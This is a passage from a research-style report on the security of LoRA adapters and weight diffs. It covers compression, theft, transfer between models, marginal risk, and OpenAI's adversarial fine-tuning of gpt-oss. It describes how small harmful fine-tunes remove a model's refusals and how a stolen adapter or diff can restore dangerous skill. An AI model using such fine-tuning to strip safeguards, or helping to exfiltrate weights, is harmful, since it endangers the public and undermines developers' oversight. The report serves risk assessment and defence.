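Training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. These shares are approximate, because most of the gain from 13 numbers came from two competition tests with 30 and 40 problems, and because Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from an earlier study.

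Supervised training did much worse at this size, scoring 83 per cent on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120, compared with 91 and 95 per cent for reinforcement learning. If the untrained model really scored 88.2 per cent, supervised training lowered its score. Morris and colleagues explain that a worked answer mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and the model has to learn both because nothing distinguishes them. They found that supervised training needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

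The result also depends on the base model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. On the 3B Qwen model, training 16 numbers gave less than a third of the full improvement. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and they suggest that a trillion-parameter model might need only a handful for many tasks. That estimate extends the trend far beyond the models they tested.

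They suggest that so few numbers can have such a large effect because the model may already know the mathematics, and training may only change its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. If so, the 26 bytes bring out an existing ability rather than teach a new one. A similarly small file might then bring out a dangerous skill that the base model already has.

### Beyond mathematics

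Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and say the finding may not carry over to other fields. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, have since extended it to programming, general-knowledge reasoning and writing database queries. They trained an ordinary adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it, which gave the smaller adapter feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt. The TinyLoRA adapter kept 84 to 97 per cent of the larger adapter's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times more compressible.

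In mathematics training, this two-step method produced about 10 per cent more reward than applying TinyLoRA directly. Someone who already has a large adapter may therefore be able to reproduce its effect in a much smaller one by doing another training run.

Zhu and colleagues also used the change's small size to prove that the improvement was not just memorised answers. Their formula limits how far accuracy can fall on new problems of the same kind, and the limit is tighter for smaller changes. For a 208-bit change trained on 10,000 problems, the limit is about 9 percentage points. For an 88-megabyte adapter, the formula provides no guarantee, because the file is large enough to store the whole training set.

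In robotics, *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to adjust how high a robot holds an object while carrying it, which changes the style of a task the model can already do. None of this work was an attempt to teach a model facts absent from its training data.

### Room for new facts

Facts are harder to compress than a change of style. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much language models could store by training them on artificial facts with a known information content. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but only if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

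If adapters could store facts just as densely, they would have room for the following amounts:

| Adapter | Numbers | File size | Facts at 2 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA | 13 | 26 bytes | 26 bits |
| Rank 1, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 MB | 0.75 MB |
| Rank 16, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 million | 88 MB | 11 MB |
| Rank 256, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 billion | 1.4 GB | 175 MB |
| Rank 16, every expert of Kimi K2 | 10.2 billion | 20 GB | 2.6 GB |

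An eleven-megabyte file holds 88 million bits. At Thinking Machines Lab's figure of one bit per token, that would be enough to memorise roughly 65 million words, which is several hundred long books, or the specialist literature of a narrow field.

An actual adapter would probably hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure comes from training whole models on each fact 1,000 times. Few fine-tuning runs repeat facts that often, and an adapter can make only low-rank changes. A model may also store a fact without being able to use it to solve a problem.

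*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is the usual source for the opposite worry, that adapters learn too little. To see what happens near the limit of an adapter's capacity, Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on large sets of instructions and worked reasoning. All of them learned at about the same rate at first. As the low-rank ones ran out of capacity, they kept improving but gained less from each further step of training. A developer training a model on a large new body of scientific text would therefore have reason to use a high rank or full fine-tuning, either of which produces a bigger file.

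For a narrow hazardous subject, an adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because finding accurate data and training the model to use it are harder. The facts also don't have to be in the weights, since a user can paste a document into the prompt or give the model a search tool. If an adapter is valuable mainly for the facts it contains, the documents it was trained on need at least as much protection as the adapter.

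### Refusals and lossy compression

Changing a model's willingness to answer should take the least information, and the small amount of training data needed supports this. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fewer than 100 harmful examples undid much of a model's safety training. If each example had 200 tokens and each token carried one bit of information, the whole set would contain at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes.

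Even so, compression can destroy such a change. Liu, Sun and colleagues took four open chat models and fully fine-tuned them on a small set of harmful examples. They then compressed the diffs with BitDelta, the one-bit method. A GPT-4 grader judged the models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a clearly harmful answer:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the diff at one bit |
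|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 26 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 | 93 | 69 |
| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 24 | 25 |

Compressing the diff almost completely restored the smaller Llama model's refusals, but most of the harmful change survived in Mistral. This fine-tuning had not made Qwen more harmful, so there was nothing to restore. Compressing the whole fine-tuned model to 8 bits per weight left the harmful behaviour nearly unchanged.

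The one-bit diffs also lost some useful learning. After ordinary instruction training, Llama-2-7B answered 63.9 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, and compressing the diff from that training lowered the score to 57.6. Compressing the diff from the harmful examples lowered the score from 56.0 to 53.0. For the Llama models, compression removed much more of the harmful change than of the general improvement.

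Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that the harmful training had broken the model's internal link between a dangerous request and a refusal, and that compression repaired it. A simpler possible explanation is that a short training run barely changes most weights, so the signs of those changes are largely noise. BitDelta gives every change in a matrix the same size, which could obscure the small change from a short run while preserving the larger one from long chat training.

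The result is weak evidence that compression would protect a stolen file. Liu, Sun and colleagues considered a company that compresses its customers' fine-tuned models to save memory, so the attacker can't choose the compression method. Someone smuggling out a diff could test the compressed version first and choose a larger file if compression had removed the dangerous capability. An adapter trained at low rank from the start is already small, so it doesn't need this step. The experiment also tested only whether the models would answer, not whether their answers would help anyone do harm.

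The finding is more useful as a warning about the small sizes reported in compression studies, which mostly used general tests such as school mathematics, truthfulness and conversation. A compressed diff can do well on these tests even if it has lost the particular behaviour that matters.

### From mathematics to hazardous fields

The limit of about one bit per episode applies wherever the same kind of algorithm learns from a right-or-wrong mark, not just in mathematics. The information from the marks should therefore fit in a small adapter in a hazardous field too. How much skill the model gains from that information depends on what the base model can already do and how often its attempts succeed.

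Parts of cybersecurity closely resemble mathematics, in that software can automatically check whether an attack on a test system worked, so a developer can run many thousands of attempts. But a realistic attack may take hundreds of steps, and a model that rarely succeeds learns little from each attempt. Partial credit for intermediate steps would give the model more to learn from, which might require a larger adapter.

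Biology fits the pattern less well. A developer can grade written answers quickly, but a laboratory experiment may take weeks and fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's advice. Training would have to rely more on expert documents and worked answers, the kind of training in which very small adapters did worst. Skill in biology also depends more on specific facts, and reinforcement learning can't bring out a fact that the base model never learned.

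No study described here, including Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss, reported the smallest adapter that could carry a dangerous skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to work out how much releasing a model would simplify an unsafe task, though they tested it on ordinary language tasks such as mathematics and translation.

The evidence shows that small size is not a sign of safety. An ordinary adapter of a few tens of megabytes can easily hold the changes that make a model willing to help with dangerous requests, as well as everything a large reinforcement-learning run is likely to teach it. If larger models continue to need smaller changes, a file of the same size will unlock more dangerous capability as base models improve.

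## What use is an adapter without its base model?

An adapter or weight diff can unlock a dangerous skill only when used with the model it changes. Someone who steals only the adapter for a closed-weight model doesn't have the model needed to run it.

With an adapter loaded, each adapted matrix turns its input x into an output y:

y = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The thief has A, B, α and r, but not W. In the three-by-three example given earlier, the input x = (1, 0, 0) produces Wx = (2, 1, 0) and BAx = (0.1, 0.2, −0.1). Without W, the thief could compute BAx but not Wx, which makes up most of the output. In a real model the thief couldn't compute even BAx, because x comes from earlier layers that the thief doesn't have either.

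A full weight diff also can't be run without its base model. A merged model, however, runs on its own, so whoever steals it has in effect stolen the base model too. A testing team that merges an adapter into a frontier model therefore has to guard a second copy of the frontier weights, one that refuses less or is more skilled than the original. If the base model's weights are open, it hardly matters whether the adapter has been merged, since anyone can run the adapter as soon as it leaks.

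### The LLaMA diffs of 2023

Academic groups once relied on this dependence to share models they had no right to distribute. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

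Ten days later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) announced a version of the smallest LLaMA model that could follow instructions. The team had fine-tuned the model's 7 billion weights on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and estimated that repeating the work would cost under $600. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university centre behind the project, published the data and the training recipe immediately, but said only that it intended to release the weights. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news commentary, the team was holding them back while it talked to Meta. The commentary noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's terms.

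Stanford's solution was to publish a diff, which a listing by a model-hosting company, Featherless AI's *tatsu-lab/alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), dates to 13 April. The European Open Source AI Index explains that the weights came out in this form because Alpaca was based on LLaMA. tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, the download page, gives three steps for rebuilding the model:

1. Convert Meta's LLaMA weights to a common file format.
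2. Download the diff.
3. Run a script that combines the two and saves the recovered Alpaca weights.

A copy of the script on GitVerse, a code-hosting site, shows that the method was plain subtraction. The result was uncompressed, so at about 14 gigabytes it was as big as the model whose distribution it was meant to avoid.

Vicuna and OpenAssistant also released LLaMA-based models in a similar way that spring. Vicuna's developers published differences for users to add to Meta's weights. OpenAssistant's developers published a bit-by-bit comparison of their model with Meta's, like the lossless storage system described earlier, so users needed an exact copy of Meta's model to recover anything.

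By the time Stanford's diff appeared, the LLaMA weights had been circulating for almost six weeks. Anyone with the leaked copy could follow the same three steps as an approved researcher. Releasing a diff let Stanford avoid distributing Meta's property, as intended, but it did not control who could use Alpaca. Stanford had little to protect anyway, because the training data was public and the training was cheap. The same leak would also have made a diff from an expensive, secret training run usable.

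### How an inert file becomes usable

An adapter doesn't expire, so a thief can keep it until the base model becomes available. Developers have several times released the weights of models they first kept closed. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November. xAI opened its Grok chatbot to users in November 2023 and released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. Grok-2 came out in August 2024, and its weights followed a year later.

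By then a model is usually no longer among the most capable, which limits what an old adapter for it can do. The released weights may also differ from the ones the adapter was made for. The Grok-1 release contained the weights from the end of pretraining, before xAI had trained the model for conversation. An adapter made for the chat version would have been applied to a slightly different base model.

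An adapter also becomes usable if someone steals its base model. A thief who gets the full weights could fine-tune them without the adapter, so the adapter only saves that work, which is greatest for an adapter that raises the model's skill. The adapter and the base could be stolen in either order, or by two different groups who then trade.

The third way is to run the adapter on the system that already serves the base model. A person with permission to load adapters there, or with a stolen account that has it, could do this without copying the base. Outsiders rarely have this option with closed models, because fine-tuning services generally accept training data from customers and keep the resulting weights on the provider's machines. The risk therefore comes mainly from employees, contractors and intruders.

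### Moving a fine-tune to another version

A thief might also try the file on a different model, which works best when the two models are closely related. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) found this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* by moving diffs between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. They subtracted the pretrained version of one model from its instruction-trained version and added the difference to the pretrained version of the other, with no further training.

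The fair way to judge the transfer is to compare how much a diff improves its own base with how much it improves the other one. The table gives the change in percentage points, calculated from their scores:

| Test | 3.0 diff on Llama 3.0 | 3.0 diff on Llama 3.1 | 3.1 diff on Llama 3.1 | 3.1 diff on Llama 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 | +27.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 | +27.4 |
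| Following instructions (IFEval) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 | +42.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 | +3.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 | +3.3 |

Each diff kept about nine-tenths of its improvement in mathematics, and nearly all of its improvement in following instructions, when applied to the other version of the model. The newer diff lost around half of its gain in general knowledge and more than half of its gain in science when applied to the older model. Even so, a thief with a diff for one version of a model could get most of its effect by applying it to a sister version.

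The same team also fine-tuned Llama 3.0 for Turkish and applied that diff to the instruction-trained Llama 3.1, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent. A diff for Sinhala did not help, because Llama 3.1 already scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0. An old file can therefore lose its value even if it is compatible with a new base model, because the new model may already have the ability the file would add.

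To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They took three snapshots from the main pretraining stage and two from the later stage on higher-quality data, and fine-tuned all five on the same mathematics problems. The last snapshot scored 65.5 per cent on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5 with it. When they instead added the diff from the snapshot just before it, the score rose to 77.1, but adding the diff from the earliest snapshot lowered it from 65.5 to 19.6.

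Lin and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the models' weights. If two models are close enough that every point on the straight line between their weights also performs well, a change that works for one tends to work for the other. Once further training has moved a model too far away, the old change pushes its weights in the wrong direction. More fine-tuning raised the model that had fallen to 19.6 per cent to 78.6 per cent, about 3 points above ordinary fine-tuning. But that required the full training set, and anyone who has that data can fine-tune the model without the stolen diff.

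These experiments used full diffs. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested an intermediate case with adapters by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on different kinds of text and then attaching adapters made for the original model. How well the adapters worked depended on the kind of text, so an old adapter may or may not still work well after a small routine update to its base model.

Redesigning the base model does disable an adapter. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter that personalises a language model on a phone. When the phone's maker replaces the model, the new one has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its layers, and a new numbering of words, so many of the adapter's matrix pairs have nothing to attach to. Image models have the same problem. According to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), adapters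 for Stable Diffusion XL can't be applied directly even to a slimmed-down version of the same model.

### Moving an adapter to an unrelated model

Two models with identical dimensions can still be incompatible. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) attributes this to internal coordinates, which separately trained models may arrange differently. Suppose one model uses its fifth internal number to represent French and its ninth to represent computer code, while another does the reverse. The two could behave identically, but an adapter that improves the first model's code by strengthening the ninth number would make the second model favour French. Real models spread each feature over many numbers, so matching one model's coordinates to another's is harder than swapping two numbers.

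Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, tried to calculate the match from the weights alone:

1. The software takes a singular value decomposition of each weight matrix in both base models and keeps the most important pieces.
2. It finds the linear map that brings the first model's main directions as close as possible to the second model's.
3. It uses the aligned directions to convert the adapter into one that fits the second model.

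This needs no training data and took less than ten minutes on a single chip. They tested it on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, using four multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. They report that transferred adapters improved scores by an average of 0.85 per cent relative to the base, against 0.98 per cent for adapters trained directly on the second model. But the sixteen results in their table average about 0.7 and 1.3 per cent respectively.

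The direct adapters taught the models so little that there was not much to transfer. The exception was a test of everyday common sense on the Llama model, where direct training raised the score from 56.6 to 60.9 per cent, but the transferred adapter reached only 56.7. Transferred adapters did better on a harder science test, gaining 2 to 4 points on two of the four models, but that test has only about 1,000 questions, and chance alone can shift a score by a point or more. The study is poor evidence that a substantial skill can be transferred between model families in this way.

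*Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) got clearer results by transferring the adapter's behaviour to a second model instead of copying its matrices. The second model writes practice questions in the style of five examples from the original training data. A filter trained on the full original data discards questions that look artificial. The first model, with its adapter loaded, answers the rest, and the team trains a new adapter for the second model on those answers. Each task took about ten hours on one chip.

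On 27 reasoning tasks, Llama-2-7B with its adapters averaged 43.3 per cent and Gemma-7B without any averaged 37.8. After the transfer, Gemma averaged 44.1 or 45.4, depending on which model was used as the filter. Its score in Python programming rose from 37.9 to 48.7 per cent, although the Llama model used as its teacher had scored only 27.2. Llama can't have supplied all of the skill with a score that low, so the training probably brought out ability that Gemma already had. Gemma gained less than 1 point on general knowledge tests, which Wang, Ghosh and colleagues suggest depend more on pretraining.

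Transfer between unrelated models therefore works, at least for small models and ordinary tasks. But *Cross-LoRA* needs the weights of the original base, and *Trans-LoRA* needs the original base running with the adapter. A thief who has only an adapter for a closed model can't meet either condition. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) concludes more generally that moving updates between models requires a known correspondence between them, information about the second model's internal directions, or calibration data.

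*GRAFT* (2026) comes closest to using an adapter by itself. It uses an ordinary adapter from one model as the starting point for training another, so the new model begins with some of what the first one learned. It still needs training data for the task. A thief with good data for a hazardous field might save some computing time, but that data would be harder to get than the computing time.

*Trans-LoRA* suggests another way a variant's abilities could leak, because its second model learned entirely from answers. A person who can send questions to an elicited variant could train another model on its answers without taking any file. Alpaca's makers did much the same with text-davinci-003, whose weights they never had.

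### What someone can learn from the file alone

Even an adapter that no one can run contains information about its base. The shapes of A and B give the dimensions of each adapted matrix, and the labels in the file usually show which layer each pair belongs to. Suppose Kimi K2 were a secret model and someone obtained an adapter for all of its experts. The file would show the two matrix widths and the numbers of matrices, experts and layers, which multiply out to

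7,168 × 2,048 × 3 × 384 × 60 ≈ 1.01 trillion

which is nearly the model's full parameter count. Companies that keep their architectures secret would consider this a serious disclosure to competitors, although it would not help anyone build a weapon. An adapter on the attention matrices alone would give away the number of layers and the model's width, but not the size of the experts.

An adapter's weights may be enough to identify its base model. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* identifies the model from correlations between adapters' weights, without any watermark. This could help an investigator who finds an unlabelled file and has candidates to compare it with.

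For image models, researchers have also begun to infer an adapter's purpose from its weights. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) tries to detect, without generating any images, adapters for making child sexual abuse material. The method takes the main direction of change in each adapted matrix and joins these directions into one list of numbers. Neither step requires the base model. The study concludes that hidden capabilities leave detectable traces in the weights.

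Recognising a known kind of adapter is easier than working out what an unfamiliar one is for. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning often changes related content as well as its main target, so finding what changed doesn't show what the maker intended. A thief with a single adapter for a secret language model would also have no similar adapters with known purposes to compare it with.

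The strongest result on training data comes from *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (Yao, 2024), which examines whether an adapter alone could expose the private photographs used to train it. People often fine-tune an image model on a few pictures of one person and link them to a made-up word, so that prompts containing the word produce new images of that person. Yao assumes the attacker knows neither the word nor the photographs.

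The attacker first uses public pictures to fine-tune the base model repeatedly on different people's faces, and trains a second network to turn each resulting adapter into a substitute for the prompt. When he later obtains a stranger's adapter, the network produces a substitute prompt for it, and the fine-tuned model generates an image of the face the adapter was trained on.

Yao trained the network on 5,000 people from a set of celebrity portraits and tested it on others from the same set, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. Face-recognition software identified the right person with 99 per cent accuracy, the same as for images made with the secret word. Two earlier reconstruction methods reached about 1 per cent. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 the accuracy was 97 per cent, and the attack also worked on objects such as a toy duck. Defences that add random noise during training stopped the attack only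 by making the adapter useless to its owner.

The attack depends on several assumptions:

- The base model, its architecture and the fine-tuning method are public.
- The attacker has public images of the same general kind as the private ones.
- Recovering the person or object counts as success, even if the picture differs from every original photograph.

The third assumption makes the task much easier. Each adapter was trained on three to six images of one subject, solely to reproduce it, so the attack recovers what the adapter was built to show. An adapter trained on thousands of laboratory documents has no single subject to recover.

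The first assumption rules out a closed model, because the attacker needs the base both to train the second network and to generate the final image. Yao's result therefore doesn't show that a thief could extract confidential text from an adapter for a language model whose weights are secret. If the base later became available, the thief could prompt the adapted model directly, which would put any documents it had memorised at risk, along with the skill.

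## How much harm does a leak add when the base model is public?

When the base model is open-weight, a thief who gets the adapter has the complete elicited variant and can run it on private machines, where no developer can monitor it or shut it down. The base is easy to get. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. On this view, the adapter is the only part of a dangerous model that anyone still controls, so its owner should guard it as closely as they would guard a whole model.

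The reply is that anyone can fine-tune a public base model, so securing one adapter only withholds something other people can make. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Each argument holds for some would-be attackers. A biologist with a grudge and a gaming computer could use a leaked adapter but probably couldn't make one. A government laboratory could make its own, so it would gain little from the leak. How much harm the leak adds depends on how many would-be attackers are like the biologist, how much the file helps them and how long they would otherwise have had to wait for similar help.

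### Counting only the added harm

Marginal risk is the harm a leak adds beyond what people could already do without it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open-weight releases in this way, though they find that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. For a leaked adapter or diff, the idea can be written as a product:

marginal risk = gain × share of attackers who could not reproduce it × time until an equivalent exists

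The harm a leak adds depends on how much the leaked file improves on the best tools an attacker already has, such as other open models, public fine-tunes, search engines and textbooks. It also depends on the share of attackers who couldn't train an equivalent themselves, and on how long it takes after the leak for someone to publish a file or model that does the same job.

Suppose that 100 people want to carry out the same kind of attack and are able to run the base model. The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates:

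| | Cheap adapter that reduces refusals | Expensive adapter that raises skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in each attacker's monthly chance of success | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Share who could not make an equivalent | 40 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Time until an equivalent is public | half a month | 6 months |
| Extra successful attacks | 100 × 0.01 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 6 = 28.5 |

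The expensive adapter adds about 140 times as many successful attacks. A factor of twelve comes from time, a factor of five from the gain, and a factor of just over two from the share of attackers who couldn't make their own adapter.

This assumes the gain stays the same until an equivalent appears. If public models close the gap steadily over the six months, the total halves to about 14. If they already perform as well as the adapted model, the gain and the marginal risk are both zero, however much the adapter cost to train.

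The calculation also counts every attack equally, however much damage it does. An expected 0.2 extra attacks is a small matter if the attackers deface websites, but not if they release a contagious pathogen.

A leak can add harm even when other people could train an equivalent adapter, because they may never publish one. Hobbyists have harmless reasons to want a model that refuses less, so they publish such versions soon after a popular release. Few people who could train a model to help with a biological weapon would want to, and fewer still would post the result. People who couldn't train such a model themselves might never get access to one, even if it had been technically feasible for years.

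### What an equivalent costs to make

Replication cost is the money, data, skill and time an outsider would need to make an equivalent file. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model by what they can do:

- Ordinary users run models with existing software and bypass tools, and don't change the weights.
- Skilled developers can train adapters on a single server.
- Professional teams can fine-tune every weight and build larger systems around the model.
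- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the developer's own team.

A skilled developer can make an adapter that reduces refusals, but perhaps only a well-resourced actor could reproduce a frontier laboratory's adapter that raises a model's skill. An ordinary user could load either in minutes. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that once a capable team has removed a model's safeguards and released the modified model, people with few resources can run it.

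The clearest published figure for the cost of a skill-raising run is an assumption from Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss, in which they imagined an attacker with a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars. They don't report what their own training cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of the larger base model at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour. The assumed budget is of the same order as the cost of the chip time used to train the base model.

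A leaked adapter saves an outsider the cost of expert data, grading software and failed experiments, as well as computing.

Running a model costs far less than training it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) estimates that one long simulated network attack with the open model GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at its developer's advertised prices. Someone with a stolen adapter couldn't use the developer's service and would have to rent or buy servers, which could cost more. Even so, the cost of running a very large model would deter far fewer people than the cost of fine-tuning one for a hazardous field.

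### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. To simulate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software.

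One stage of training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while largely preserving its general ability. For biology, the team also trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions drawn from public and internal data. Assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, in a version that did not refuse. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking:

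| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
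| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the written answers above that of human experts. On the published protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts' median of 42 per cent, as did every other model OpenAI tested. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned models performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

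These comparisons probably exaggerate the lead over other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. They attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. Many outsiders could remove the refusals themselves, and the browser is not part of the weights. Someone who stole the fine-tuned weights would therefore have gained less from OpenAI's data and expertise than one might expect from the budget.

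The cybersecurity training achieved less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. They held back the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On five simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints.

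The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mainly through general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues calculate that it would reach a 75 per cent success rate on the professional puzzles if it had about 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but they would probably attract attention on a live system.

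OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the company's High threshold in either field. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological threat. The marginal risk was also low, since OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned version without any fine-tuning.

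Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine of them. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had set internal thresholds in advance for High capability in biology, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than the one the method assumes. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the weights for others to develop further.

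Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was small and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. Most of the tests were also harmless substitutes for dangerous work. A written test can't show whether a novice has the manual skill to carry out an experiment, so a high score could just as easily overstate the danger.

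OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned weights, even though it judged them to be below its High threshold. This is consistent with releasing the base model, which had many legitimate uses to weigh against its risks. The versions trained for biological and cyber misuse had few such uses, and the public lost almost nothing when OpenAI withheld them.

### Newer base models

A result from August 2025 is weak evidence about an adapter for a model released a year later. Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that it scored below o3, but open models have since scored higher than o3 on a broad measure of capability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capability index. In its May 2026 data, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, o3 scored 147.3 and Kimi K2.6, an open model released that April, scored 151.6, though the uncertainty ranges for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap.

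The index measures general ability, so it doesn't establish whether a fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 would pass OpenAI's threshold in biology. But OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. A team that repeated the gpt-oss experiment on a 2026 model would start from a much stronger base and might well get a different result.

Government institutes tested open models in 2026, though they did not repeat that experiment. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cybersecurity without special effort to raise their performance, and says its results probably underestimate the models slightly. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers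 asked again. Because refusals hardly interfered, an adapter that reduces them would have added almost nothing in these tests.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cybersecurity when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. An adapter that improves the model's skills could therefore still add something, although OpenAI's cybersecurity result shows that even a good training team may fail to close the gap.

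Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. But Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its preparedness report on Code World Model, an open model for programming, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. A leaked adapter undermines that reasoning, because people can use it without that expertise.

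### When the base never learned the subject

Some developers remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. An adapter for such a base model would have to supply the missing knowledge.

The best-known test of data filtering on language models is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study led by Kyle O'Brien, who is also one of Casper's co-authors. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. According to Tse and colleagues, recent studies find that filtered models resist adversarial fine-tuning far better than models whose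 developers added safeguards after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

Filtering training data doesn't always remove hazardous knowledge from a model. OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After both models had been trained in the same way not to refuse requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability predicted. The filtering had made no clear difference, so an adapter would have had little missing knowledge to restore.

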